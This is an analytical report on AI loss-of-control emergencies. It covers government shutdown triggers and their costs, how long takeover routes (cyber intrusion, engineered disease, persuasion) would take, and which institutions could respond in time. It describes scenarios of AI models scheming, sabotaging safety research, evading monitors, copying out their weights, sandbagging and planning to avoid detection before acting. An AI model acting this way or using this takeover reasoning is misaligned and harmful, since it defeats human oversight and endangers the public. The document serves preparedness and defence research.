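Exercises are good at finding missing options. A player who asks for a list of machines to unplug, and learns that nobody has one, has probably found a real gap. The RAND analysts might not have known about secret government plans, but the group of only current and former officials had the same doubts about shutting machines down. A concern raised in all four runs is also better evidence than the worry about compromised telecommunications, which came up in only one.

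The time the players took is very weak evidence of how fast a real government would respond. They were already in the room, someone had prepared their briefing, and they had to reach a recommendation before the session ended. Real officials might be asleep or abroad, and their lawyers might disagree. The RAND players also stopped at advising the president, so the exercise left out effect time.

A different kind of drill could measure part of officials' reaction time. Organisers could phone the responsible officials without warning on a Sunday night and time how long they took to get a test machine in a commercial data centre switched off. This would give a real response time, although it would not account for a hostile AI's attempts to evade shutdown.

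### The companies' plans for the day after

Executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are privately preparing for a public and political revolt after a catastrophic AI event, according to *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi 2026, Axios, 9 October). They think the event would most likely be a cyberattack that cut off banking, internet access or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Curi they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

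The planning consists mainly of educating members of Congress. Executives believe that regulation cannot pass now, but they want to influence the laws that would follow a disaster. This is a shrewd use of their time, because the emergency laws of 1933, 2001 and 2020 all drew on existing drafts or proposals, and people who have a text ready can expect to influence the next one. However, this planning would do nothing to stop an AI during the disaster.

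OpenAI told Axios that its teams also hold preparedness exercises on a range of scenarios, which it does not treat as inevitable. It did not say what the teams had tested or how quickly they had responded. Anthropic declined to comment.

### Who would decide, and on what trigger

A useful emergency plan specifies who may give the order, what event allows it and how long it should take. Researchers have worked on such plans for AI since at least 2024, when Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined the US government's readiness for loss of control and other threats in *AI Emergency Preparedness*. Published plans have since described responses in more detail, but they are still vague about when to carry them out.

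Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for accidents, such as a group of AI agents competing for the same resources faster than people can follow, because an accident like this stops once something breaks the connection between the agents. The breaker can then reset. He recommends step-by-step escalation against an AI that deliberately works against its operators, because it will adapt to each step. He sorts both kinds of response into three classes of severity.

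| Class | How far containment goes | Against deliberate resistance | Against an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One data centre at most | Closer monitoring, isolating the system | Automatic off switches, compulsory human checks |
| 1 | Serious restrictions on critical infrastructure | Cutting networks, denying the AI computing power | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks |
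| 2 | Widespread shutdown of critical infrastructure | Switching off power and factories | Shutdowns across several countries at once |

The July 2026 incident probably belongs in class 0, since OpenAI could stop its own tests. Gruetzemacher expects a big jump from there to class 1, because an AI that has left one data centre is unlikely to be running in only two or three others.

His scheme requires responders to know whether they face an accident or an opponent, but he leaves out detection and verification. The RAND players would have had the same trouble with his scheme as with the scenario. A circuit breaker could still act while they were finding out which they faced, but it would not be sensible for them to start switching off power stations before they knew.

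| Plan | Who decides | Trigger | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gruetzemacher, accidents | An automatic system, or a regulator for some national measures | Limits set in advance, with no values given | Automatic steps are immediate; otherwise not stated |
| Gruetzemacher, deliberate resistance | Higher levels of authority at each step, up to the top of government | Damage roughly equal to what containment would cause | Not stated |
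| RAND's preparedness report | Developers, under protocols they still have to define | No agreed threshold exists | Containment should be "rapid" |
| Apollo's playbook | Not stated | Not stated | Plans should be "easy-to-enact" |
| OpenAI's internal rule | Its safety, security and research teams | A most-severe alert that staff cannot show to be false | 30 minutes |

In RAND's report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no consensus on the best warning signs. They want developers to define and rehearse escalation procedures, and governments to consider making incident reports compulsory. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

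Apollo's playbook, by Stix and colleagues, concentrates on prevention. It recommends limiting where people deploy an AI, what resources it can reach and what it has permission to do. It calls for emergency plans but leaves their contents to others. It separates a minor "deviation" from a "bounded" loss of control by the level of economic damage at which US agencies treat an event as national. A government could use that threshold to trigger a response, but only after the damage had happened. The playbook also describes an AI that is accumulating resources without yet causing a loss of control, which would stay below the threshold until it acted.

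A trigger based on events would avoid this problem. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes escalating an incident at once, without first confirming harm, if a developer loses control of its model, if the model's parameters leave the developer's computers, or if an AI helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But escalation here means bringing in other countries, which still have to agree on what to do. Chatham House, a British think tank, suggests that international bodies prepare protocols they can activate without waiting for governments to reach consensus.

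Someone also has to detect the event that triggers a response plan. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven indicators, including scheming and deception, but an AI that schemes competently would hide both. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 14 specialists for *Signals in the Noise*, conclude that public information alone cannot reveal loss of control in real time or with high confidence. They think the most reliable source is network traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models. A government without access to that traffic would have to rely on a company to report the problem.

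### Britain's missing powers

Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, concluded in September 2025 that the British government lacked the powers it would need to intervene in an AI crisis. According to TIME, the centre wants officials to be able to make technology companies share information and restrict public access to their models in an emergency. Ministers might first have to ask Parliament for a new law, whereas in February 2020 they could use a 1984 public health law the same day they needed it.

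It is also unclear which minister would be responsible. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues found that no British body has the job of working out what all departments together would need in an AI crisis (*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, 2026). The national risk register treats AI as a long-running problem instead of a possible sudden emergency. They recommend naming a lead institution for each type of crisis in advance, which would cost little and avoid a later dispute over who is in charge.

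They also rated 13 abilities a government might need, such as containing a model or shutting off its computing power, against a set of severe scenarios. They judged that, for all but one, a competent government usually could not improvise the ability in time. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once, with no substitute for any of them, so a single gap could defeat the response. Scenarios involving biological or cyber attacks looked more manageable because existing institutions already had some of the abilities.

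These ratings are the judgements of a small research team, which considers them tentative. They cover 13 of the 65 abilities on the team's list, with at most two ratings for each. The method deliberately sets no triggers, so it can suggest what a government should have ready but not when to use it.

### The cost of a mistaken shutdown

Planners have good reason to be vague about triggers, because shutting down infrastructure can kill people. Gruetzemacher proposes that officials use a class of containment once the incident's damage roughly reaches the damage the containment would do.

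When an accident is visible, it is sensible for officials to wait until it has cost as much as a shutdown would before ordering one, because they will never pay more than twice the lowest possible cost. Suppose an accident costs $1 billion a day and a shutdown would cost $10 billion. If the accident continues, officials will order the shutdown after ten days and pay at most $20 billion in total, whereas with perfect foresight they would have ordered it at once and paid $10 billion. If the accident ends by itself after four days, they will have paid $4 billion and avoided an unnecessary shutdown.

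An AI in its preparation phase may cause almost no damage until it is ready to act, so the rule could tell officials to wait until after the point of no return. They would have to act on the chance of future harm instead. If p is the probability that the alarm is real, q the probability that a shutdown would work, L the loss it would prevent and C the harm it would cause, then a shutdown is worthwhile when

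p × q × L > C

Suppose that cutting off a country's networks would kill 10,000 people, that a takeover would kill a million, and that the shutdown has an even chance of stopping it. With these invented numbers, officials should act once the alarm has a 2% chance of being real. At that threshold, 49 out of 50 shutdowns would be responses to false alarms. American officers held 147 calls about possible missile threats in 18 months, and no attack came. No country could shut down its networks that often. Gruetzemacher therefore requires extremely high confidence and approval from the highest political level for the most drastic class of responses. He admits that officials may not reach such confidence quickly.

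The chance of success may also be low. Vermeer, who worked on the Robot Insurgency exercise, examined three ways of fighting an AI that had spread around the world: an electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion at high altitude, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools to hunt the rogue system. None is sure to work, and all could do great damage. Gruetzemacher notes that an AI sent to hunt another might need as much freedom as the one it was chasing.

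The calculation gets worse the longer networks have to stay off. In one of Gruetzemacher's examples, an AI hides pieces of itself on thousands of household devices, along with a program that follows the news and restarts the AI when governments begin to lift restrictions. Officials would have to keep the networks off until they had found the pieces, and C would rise every day as supply chains failed.

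Preparation can lower C. If backup generators, food stores and manual controls reduced deaths in the example shutdown from 10,000 to 1,000, officials could justify acting at a probability of 0.2%, which would let them act on weaker evidence and probably sooner. Gruetzemacher considers food the easiest place to start because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but he says no country has acted on their findings.

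## Scenarios and experiments on how long each takeover route would take

Nobody has seen an AI take power, so most estimates of how long it would take start from how fast an AI might become capable of it. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom uses "takeoff" to mean the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence, which is AI that is far better than people at almost every mental task. He sorts takeoffs into three classes by length and considers how much time each would leave for politics.

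| Takeoff | Length | What people could do during it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Adapt, try out policies, negotiate treaties and build new institutions |
| Moderate | Months or years | Use the institutions they already have, with little time to create others |
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Rely on whatever they prepared beforehand |

Nick Bostrom writes of a fast takeoff, "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost." *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls takeoffs of hours or days absurd, because scientific and engineering projects take longer than that.

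The best-known takeover scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), gives the critic some support. In it, 300,000 copies of an AI think at about 50 times human speed, but they speed up progress in AI methods only about 50 times because experiments still need computing power. *AI 2027* also predicts diminishing returns. By its arithmetic, if human researchers would run out of improvements after five to ten years, AIs working 100 times faster would run out after 18 to 37 days. On these assumptions, a takeoff could take weeks but probably not hours.

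In the scenario, it takes about a year to get from an AI that does most of a research engineer's job to one that is better than everyone at everything. Its authors think this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years. One of them, Eli Lifland, gave his own estimate in episode 50 of AXRP (2026), an AI safety podcast. His median for the time from AI that automates coding to superintelligence is two years, with about a one in five chance that it takes ten years or more.

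However, an AI takeoff would not by itself be a takeover. An AI could become superintelligent in a month and still need years to build the power stations and factories it would need to operate without people. Karnofsky also argues that enough AIs might take power without being much cleverer than people.

### Durations in the published scenarios

*AI 2027* has two endings. In the one it treats as more likely, the fictional company OpenBrain has a model, Agent-4, that is already working against it by September 2027. That month, staff find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety research. In October someone leaks their memo about this to the press, and a committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using the model. Its successor, which secretly serves Agent-4's goals, then becomes a trusted adviser to much of the American government. According to *AI 2027*, December 2027 is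 probably the last month in which people have a plausible chance of keeping control.

In this scenario, people don't notice that they have lost control. For the next two and a half years, most of them grow richer while the AIs direct the building of robots and factories. In mid-2030 the AIs use biological weapons, and most people die within hours.

In this scenario, preparation lasts about 33 months, but responders have only about three, between the first warning signs and the end of 2027. Detection works almost perfectly, but people lose because the evidence is circumstantial and officials fear a Chinese rival that is two months behind.

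Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked Lifland why such a capable AI would wait until 2030. Lifland replied that once the AI was in control, it would lose little by waiting and would want to be very sure it could survive without people. But he said the authors did not feel strongly about the year and had not thought much about the exact timing.

In a story from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, summarised in SuperSummary's study guide *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a company runs a new model, Sable, for 16 hours on 200,000 chips to see how well it does mathematics. Sable has over a trillion thoughts in that time, according to passages quoted in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If each thought were worth one word, a person would need about 14,000 years to think them all. Within an hour, Sable's reasoning has changed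 so much that the company's monitors no longer recognise plans to escape.

Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, but holds back to avoid attention. The engineers are pleased with its other results and train it further on them, without realising that this builds its plan into later copies.

The company starts selling Sable within days. Copies of Sable steal the model's files, set up a base outside the company, and spend two months quietly collecting money, helpers and access to laboratories. Over the next three months, they sabotage rival AI developers. Then an engineered disease spreads around the world. The authorities arrest a researcher, and people turn to Sable's smaller sibling model for treatments. After six months, a tenth of humanity is dead. Three years after the first run, Sable works out how to improve itself and quickly becomes a superintelligence.

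*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a process with no distinct phases. Companies, governments and cultural institutions each replace people with AI because it does the work better or more cheaply, until people have no influence over any of them. No AI has to plan this, so Gruetzemacher classes it as accidental loss of control. The paper gives no overall duration but quotes a forecast by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who sees a 50% chance that people gradually cede control in a way that leads to extinction. He puts most of that chance between 2030 and 2040, with the last deaths about a decade later.

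| Scenario | Preparation | Action | Assumption about detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | About 33 months | Hours | Staff notice in the first month, and officials overrule them |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | A little over 5 months | About 2½ years | Nobody suspects the AI, even after the disease appears |
| Kulveit and colleagues | No separate phase | No separate phase | The trends are public, but people may not recognise the harm in advance |
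| Critch | Control ceded, mostly 2030–2040 | Last deaths 2040–2050 | Not stated |

The two detailed scenarios differ in which phase is longer. In both, the point of no return comes before the disease outbreak, so a government that reacted perfectly to the outbreak would still lose.

### Break-ins and worms

The visible part of a cyber-led route could be very fast. Security companies measure breakout time, which is how long an intruder takes to move from the first machine they enter to another. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* puts the average for criminal intruders at 29 minutes in 2025, down from 48 minutes the year before, and the fastest case at 27 seconds. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of several groups of machines at Hugging Face in less than 13 hours.

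A worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, can be faster still because no one has to direct it. In July 2001 the Code Red worm infected about 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours, with the number infected doubling roughly every 37 minutes at first. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that Slammer infections doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute and reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. The spread slowed only because the worm's copies were clogging the networks.

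But neither worm gave anyone lasting power. Restarting a machine removed Slammer, and a fix for the flaw it exploited had been available for six months. Even after NotPetya, Maersk rebuilt its systems in ten days. The action phase of a cyber-led takeover might start within minutes, but it would have to last for weeks to keep people out of their equipment for longer than they needed to rebuild it. The AI would also have to spare the power stations and networks it ran on.

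Preparation time varies much more. Volt Typhoon kept its access to some American networks for at least five years, so an intruder can wait that long, though an AI may not need to. Avoiding detection also adds time. Copying Sable's eight terabytes of files over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about 18 hours. Copying them at a hundredth of that speed would be harder to notice among ordinary traffic but would take 74 days.

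METR's measurements help estimate the low end of the range. On 20 November 2026, METR reported that public models could complete new, harder tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, and that this time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. If the trend continues, the horizon will reach a working month (about 167 hours) around September 2027 and a working year (2,000 hours) about a year later.

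The horizon describes how long the work would take a person, and a model may finish a month of human work in much less than a month. However, the horizon counts a task as within reach if the model succeeds half the time, and an AI that is hiding needs to succeed far more often than that. A plan with ten steps, each with an even chance of success, would work about once in a thousand attempts. The trend suggests that preparation could get much shorter over the next two years, but it doesn't show that a model could carry out such a plan today.

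### Epidemics and factories

In July 2009 WHO observed that the new influenza virus had spread as widely in less than six weeks as earlier pandemic viruses had in more than six months. The Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus spread faster. South Africa reported it to WHO on 24 November 2021, and 77 countries had found it by 14 December, 20 days later. These dates exaggerate the speed somewhat, because the variant had reached some of those countries before anyone looked for it.

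The biologist Kevin Esvelt (2022) argues in *Delay, Detect, Defend* that a deliberate release could outpace any vaccine. The international target, promoted by CEPI, is to have a new vaccine ready within 100 days, less than a third of the time COVID-19 vaccines took. In that time, an unchecked outbreak that grew as fast as England's in March 2020 could turn one case into about 400 million. A deliberate release could also start with many cases or in several places, so defenders might lose the early weeks in which a natural outbreak is still small. Esvelt therefore puts more weight on early detection and on protective equipment that works against any airborne disease.

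No recorded epidemic supports the timescale of hours in *AI 2027*. The scenario reaches that figure by having the infection spread unnoticed first. That spread would take weeks or months and belongs to the preparation phase. Responders could use that time only if they detected an infection that caused no symptoms.

An AI that wanted to do without people would also have to build machines to do their work, which takes time. *AI 2027* compares its robot factories to the conversion of American industry in the Second World War and notes that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. The wartime conversion was slower than this comparison suggests. Ford broke ground for its Willow Run bomber plant in spring 1941 and reached its full rate of one aircraft an hour only in 1944, despite its long experience of mass-producing cars. Part of the delay came from training workers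 who were mostly new to building aircraft, which might not be necessary with robots.

The scenario assumes that a self-sufficient robot economy would double in about a year, and faster while it could still trade with people. The total time depends heavily on that figure. Growing a hundredfold takes 6.6 doublings, which is nearly seven years at one doubling a year but only 20 months at one every three months. By analogy with insects and algae, the scenario suggests that doubling times of weeks or even days may eventually be possible. No factory has come anywhere near this speed, and the superintelligence that would build such factories is hypothetical.

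An AI could avoid most of this delay if it kept some people working for it. Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* fits both the AI's development and its takeover into two years. Lifland recalled on AXRP that the AI in this scenario releases a disease and gives the vaccine only to countries that agree to help it. Sable similarly wants a disease that lets it choose whom to save, because it still needs the technology that people maintain. Production time therefore sets a firm minimum only for an AI that insists on surviving without people. An AI that relied on people would risk them breaking the agreement or switching it off.

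### Changing minds and winning allies

Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations show people acting on what an AI told them, which an AI would need human helpers to do in a takeover.

Persuading people secretly appears to be much harder. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of a certain economic policy whenever that policy came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

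At one point every eight weeks, covert persuasion would take 168 weeks, or more than three years, to match one open conversation. There is no particular reason to expect a constant rate, since the effect might level off, or it might grow if the chatbot raised the subject itself instead of waiting for the user. Covert persuasion could still do harm, because one point is enough to decide a close election. But the experiment suggests that an AI that wants to stay unnoticed would need months or years to shift public opinion.

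An AI that won over the public would also have to turn that support into political power. Voters who agreed with it about a tax would not necessarily let it run the government, and most national elections are two to five years apart. Winning a few well-placed allies could be quicker. In September 1973, junior army officers in Portugal held the first meeting of the movement that would overthrow the country's dictatorship. After 228 days of recruiting, they launched their coup on 25 April 1974, and the prime minister surrendered that evening.

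That coup succeeded, but most coup plots presumably do not. In August 1991, Soviet officials who controlled the army, the police and the secret service tried to seize power in Moscow. Their attempt collapsed in three days, partly because soldiers would not attack the parliament. Because human allies can change their minds at the last moment, any plan that requires reliable ones takes longer to prepare.

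The AI in *AI 2027* does ordinary office politics and lobbying, only much better than people do, and officials trust it because its advice is excellent. The scenario does not claim that an AI could talk anyone into anything. *AI 2027* predicts that the AI would become a trusted adviser to most senior officials within a few months of entering government. That looks fast for organisations that buy software slowly, as the scenario notes the American defence department does. The experiment on covert persuasion is little help in judging this route, because the route does not require deceiving anyone about any policy.

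Kulveit and colleagues describe the slowest version of takeover, in which AI companions, news and entertainment change what people want over many years. Nobody could say when such a process began, and people would probably disagree about whether it was harmful.

### Why an AI might combine the routes

Each takeover route has a weakness that another lacks. Persuasion is hard to notice but takes a long time to produce power. A weapon acts quickly but is impossible to overlook, and it may destroy the industry that the AI runs on. Computer intrusion provides money and information within hours, but people can take their machines back. An AI that could wait would do best to use the less noticeable methods first, and the conspicuous ones only when people could no longer respond. Both detailed scenarios follow this order, with computer intrusion and persuasion during preparation and a disease at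 the end.

Combining the routes need not make preparation much longer. If winning over officials took 12 months, securing computing power took 18 and building factories took 30, an AI doing all three at once would be ready after 30 months. But it would be more likely to be detected. Suppose each activity has an independent 3% chance of detection in any month. An AI that only built factories would have a 40% chance of remaining unnoticed for 30 months, and an AI that did all three for that long would have a 6% chance. These percentages are invented, and a capable AI might be harder to detect, but a long preparation with many parts gives defenders many chances to notice it.

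Lifland gives a similar reason why Agent-4 never escapes. An escaped AI would find few unmonitored powerful chips, and the more widely it spread, the more likely someone would be to notice and rally people against it. By staying inside the company, it has legitimate access to enormous computing power and to people in government. This preparation phase would look like a successful product and set off none of the alarms designed for a break-in.

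He thinks the strongest case for an early escape involves an AI that expects its developer to replace it and cannot pass its goals on to the next model. Developers now replace their leading models every few months, so such an AI would have to hurry and would probably act before it was ready. Its preparation might be too short for anyone to detect, but the attempt would also be more likely to fail.

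David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that in the most likely future, people would get partway through gradual disempowerment and then lose control through an alignment failure or some much faster takeover. The slow process would do much of the preparation for this without any AI planning it. Once governments, banks and armies relied on AI for everyday decisions, a misaligned system would need less additional power to take over, and the time between its first hostile step and the point of no return could be very short.

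### Which estimates survive the charge of invention

The obvious objection to all these scenarios is that their authors chose the durations, as they largely admit. In *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they wanted an "especially slow and comprehensible scenario" and that a faster one would have seemed less plausible to readers. They add in *Why did you pick this setup?* that the story arbitrarily follows one route among many, and that they predict only the ending. They compare this to a game against a chess computer, in which a spectator can't foresee the moves but can foresee who will lose. That may be a fair defence of the ending, but it doesn't support the story's estimate of five months for preparation.

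*AI 2027* made a greater effort to get the dates right. It was written one period at a time and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. But Lifland, a co-author, says the team changed little in response to their own later forecasts of the takeoff, because altering the takeoff's speed would have meant rewriting much of the story. Kokotajlo, the lead author, has since moved his median date for AI that outperforms top experts from 2028 to 2030. A later start would not by itself change how long a takeover would take, but the revision shows how much the dates depended on judgement.

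Collecting more stories would not solve this, because the people who write them belong to a small community and read one another's work. Stix and colleagues placed 12 loss-of-control scenarios from the literature on a chart of severity and persistence but did not compare their durations. They found that even the two definitions with the broadest expert backing differ on expected timelines.

Some time estimates hold up because they come from outside the scenarios and were not chosen to make a plot work. Worms have crossed the internet in minutes, and intruders have moved between machines in less than a minute. New respiratory viruses have reached dozens of countries within weeks. Large factories have taken years to reach full output. Even a persuasive or clever AI would have to wait for scheduled elections and for a virus to spread. These figures only partly measure how long a takeover would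 take.

The pattern of long, quiet preparation followed by a short action phase also holds up, though less securely. It rests on an argument about incentives that holds whether preparation takes five months or 33, but fails if the AI is impatient, expects to be replaced, or is bad at hiding, as OpenAI's agents were in July 2026. The lengths of preparation in the two stories should carry almost no weight as forecasts. The same is true of the three months between warning and point of no return in *AI 2027*, which is unfortunate because responders most need to know how much time they have.

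The table gives the widest range each kind of evidence can support. "Measured" means someone timed a similar event, though never a takeover. "Calculated" means an extrapolation from a measurement or an assumed growth rate, and "scenario" means an author chose the number. "Argued" means the value rests on reasoning alone.

| Route and phase | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-led, preparation | 13 hours, for one company's systems (measured) | At least 5 years (measured, human spies) |
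| Cyber-led, action | 10 minutes to spread (measured) | Weeks, to outlast repairs (argued) |
| Weapons-led, preparation | 5 months (scenario) | Nearly 7 years, if the AI needs its own industry (calculated) |
| Weapons-led, action | Hours (scenario); about 3 weeks to reach 77 countries (measured) | 2½ years (scenario) |
| Persuasion-led, preparation | 7½ months, for a few allies (measured, human plotters) | More than 3 years, for covert work on the public (calculated) |
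| Persuasion-led, action | Less than a day, for a coup (measured) | 2 to 5 years, if it has to wait for an election (argued) |
| Combined, preparation | 5 months (scenario) | Decades (argued) |
| Combined, action | Hours (scenario) | 2½ years (scenario) |

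## Which routes outrun which institutions

A worm that spreads in ten minutes will finish before any legislature can meet. A three-year persuasion campaign leaves almost every institution time to respond, if someone notices it. Most pairs of a route and an institution fall between these extremes, and which one is faster often depends on which of several uncertain figures is right.

### Six phases against four kinds of institution

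In the table below, an institution is outrun if even its fastest recorded reaction would probably come after the phase had ended, or if its powers could not affect the phase at any speed. It is not outrun if even a slow reaction would come before the phase ended, and undecided if the ranges for reaction time and phase length overlap. Public-health bodies share a column with regulators because both act under standing powers.

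Every verdict is based on the defenders' best case, in which someone notices the phase as it begins. Later detection would leave them less time to respond, so it could change a "not outrun" to an "outrun" but not the reverse.

| Phase and duration | Incident teams (about 1 hour to 10 days to contain) | Regulators with emergency powers (same day to 135 days) | Legislatures (23 days to over 3 years) | Militaries (47 minutes to 168 days) |
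|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-led, preparation: 13 hours for one company (measured) to 5 years or more (measured, human spies) | Not outrun. They can cut off access in hours or days, and a takeover needs far more than one company. | Undecided. An order may come the same day or after months of doubt. | Undecided. A law would be in time only against an AI that waits. | Undecided. Governments took 4 to 8 months to name most attackers. |
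| Cyber-led, action: 10 minutes to spread (measured) to weeks, to outlast repairs (argued) | Undecided. They are too late to stop the spread but might rebuild. | Undecided. An order to disconnect protects only machines the attack has not reached. | Outrun. By day 23, repairs would probably have succeeded or failed. | Outrun. Nobody would know in time what to strike. |
| Weapons-led, preparation: 5 months (scenario) to nearly 7 years (calculated) | Not outrun, if the work passes through computers they control. | Not outrun. Even 135 days would fit, though only just. | Undecided. An emergency law would fit, but ordinary laws take a year or more. | Undecided. Leaders can choose a target in days, but an army may take months to assemble. |
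| Weapons-led, action: hours (scenario) or 3 weeks to reach 77 countries (measured), up to 2½ years (scenario) | Outrun. Disconnecting the AI does not recall a disease. | Undecided. Thailand responded 4 days after the alarm, and Britain locked down after 83. | Outrun. Pandemic laws took about 8 weeks. | Outrun. Force cannot stop an outbreak. |
| Persuasion-led, preparation: 7½ months (measured, human plotters) to over 3 years (calculated) | Not outrun. OpenAI withdrew a flattering model within days. | Undecided. There is time, but honest persuasion may break no rule. | Undecided. There is time, but members may be among the targets. | Outrun. It has no lawful target. |
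| Persuasion-led, action: under a day for a coup (measured) to 5 years for an election (argued) | Outrun. They cannot disconnect the AI's human allies. | Undecided. They are too slow for a coup but not for an election. | Undecided, for the same reason. | Undecided. Soldiers helped to defeat the Moscow coup but carried out the Portuguese one. |

Thirteen of the 24 verdicts are undecided because the evidence is inconclusive. All four "not outrun" verdicts concern preparation, and six of the seven "outrun" verdicts concern action. So the institutions that have enough time mostly have it before the takeover becomes visible.

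Some verdicts rest on small margins. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the protection systems of the Large Hadron Collider, divides response time by available time. The closer this ratio is to one, the more a small error in either figure matters. For regulators facing a five-month weapons programme, the slowest recorded reaction is 135 days and the available time is 152 days, a ratio of 0.89. The five months come from Yudkowsky and Soares's story, and a figure of four months would leave the verdict undecided.

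Incident teams may also need longer than the ten days Maersk took. Kutscher describes ransomware groups in 2025 that systematically destroyed backups and attacked the software that runs a company's virtual machines. A company that has lost both takes longer to recover.

The table treats the end of each phase as the deadline, but the point of no return may come much earlier, as it does in *AI 2027*. An AI that combined the routes would be exposed to every institution during preparation, but it could then finish with the action phase that institutions handle worst. In the table, that is the release of a disease, which only public-health bodies have any chance of responding to in time.

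### A method from nuclear security

The table assumes detection at the start, but an AI's preparation would have many steps, and someone might notice any of them. Guards at nuclear sites have the same problem with thieves and saboteurs. In the 1970s Sandia, an American nuclear-weapons laboratory, developed a method to work out whether guards would arrive in time, called Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption (EASI). *EASI* (Bennett, 1977) introduced the method as simple enough for a hand-held calculator.

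The analyst chooses a target and lists the steps an intruder would take to reach it. For each step, the analyst estimates the chance of detection and the time the intruder would still need afterwards. EASI then adds up the chance that an alarm reaches the guards early enough. If *a* is the chance that a step raises an alarm and *r* is the chance that guards alerted at that step arrive before the intruder finishes, the probability of interruption is

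P = a₁r₁ + (1 − a₁)a₂r₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)a₃r₃ + …

Each term after the first covers the case in which all the earlier steps went unnoticed. An alarm requires someone to detect the intruder and get a message to the guards, so *a* is the product of those two chances.

*EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators* (Bennett and Sasser, 1978) gives the example of a saboteur who crosses a fence and breaks through two locked doors to reach a vital component. A camera outside has a 30% chance of spotting him, and each door has an alarm that works 97% of the time. Messages reach the guards 90% of the time, and the guards need about four minutes to respond.

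| Where the alarm sounds | Chance of detection | Time the saboteur still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Camera outside | 0.30 | 7.6 minutes |
| Outer door | 0.97 | 3.6 minutes |
| Inner door | 0.97 | 6 seconds |

The probability of interruption is only 0.35 because the two excellent door alarms usually sound too late. Raising the camera's chance of detection to 0.8 increases it to 0.75. Halving the guards' response time instead increases it to 0.91, because the outer door's alarm then sounds early enough.

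Sandia's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), a training course, uses a simpler version with fixed times. The analyst finds the critical detection point, which is the last step at which the intruder still needs more time to finish than the guards need to respond. Detection after that point is too late. The probability of interruption is therefore the chance of detecting the intruder at or before that point.

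This version suits a takeover because nobody has data good enough to justify a more elaborate one. The steps, times and probabilities in the following example are all invented.

| Step | Time left afterwards | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| The AI rents servers under false names | 60 days | 0.1 |
| It breaks into companies that supply power stations | 10 days | 0.3 |
| It gains control of the power stations' networks | 2 days | 0.5 |
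| It begins to lock out the operators | 2 hours | 0.9 |

An institution that needs three days can respond in time if the AI is detected at either of the first two steps. The AI gets past both undetected with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so the institution is in time with probability 0.37. The second result column below gives the results if better checks on server rentals raise the chance of detection at the first step from 0.1 to 0.5.

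| Response time | Steps that leave enough time | Chance of being in time | With better early detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | All four | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 3 days | First two | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| 45 days | First only | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Better early detection barely helps an institution that can act within an hour, but it makes one that needs 45 days five times as likely to act in time. Legislatures and armies therefore benefit most when someone else warns them early.

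Faster responses help only if they move the critical detection point. In this example, cutting a 45-day response to 11 days gains nothing, because the second step leaves only ten days. Cutting it to 9 days would raise the chance from 0.10 to 0.37. A real takeover would have more steps, so the gains would come in smaller jumps.

The calculation assumes that detections are independent, so missing one step doesn't make missing the next more likely. It also assumes that any response that arrives in time succeeds. Sandia instead separately estimates the chance that the guards defeat the intruder once they have interrupted him. If a response to the AI had an even chance of working, the one-hour institution's 0.97 would fall to 0.48.

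*Adversary Path Analysis of a Physical Protection Design Using a Stochastic Approach* criticises EASI for giving a single number with no margin of error, and uses random sampling to estimate that margin. This makes sense for a door alarm, which engineers can test a thousand times. An AI takeover can't be tested that way, so the analyst would have to invent both the probabilities and their margins of error.

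Sandia's course also assumes an intelligent intruder who looks for the path where he is least likely to be interrupted, so that path determines the site's score. Along the way, he tries to avoid detection until the critical detection point and then hurries, because an alarm after that point comes too late to stop him. An AI that knew how long its opponents needed to respond could plan the same way.

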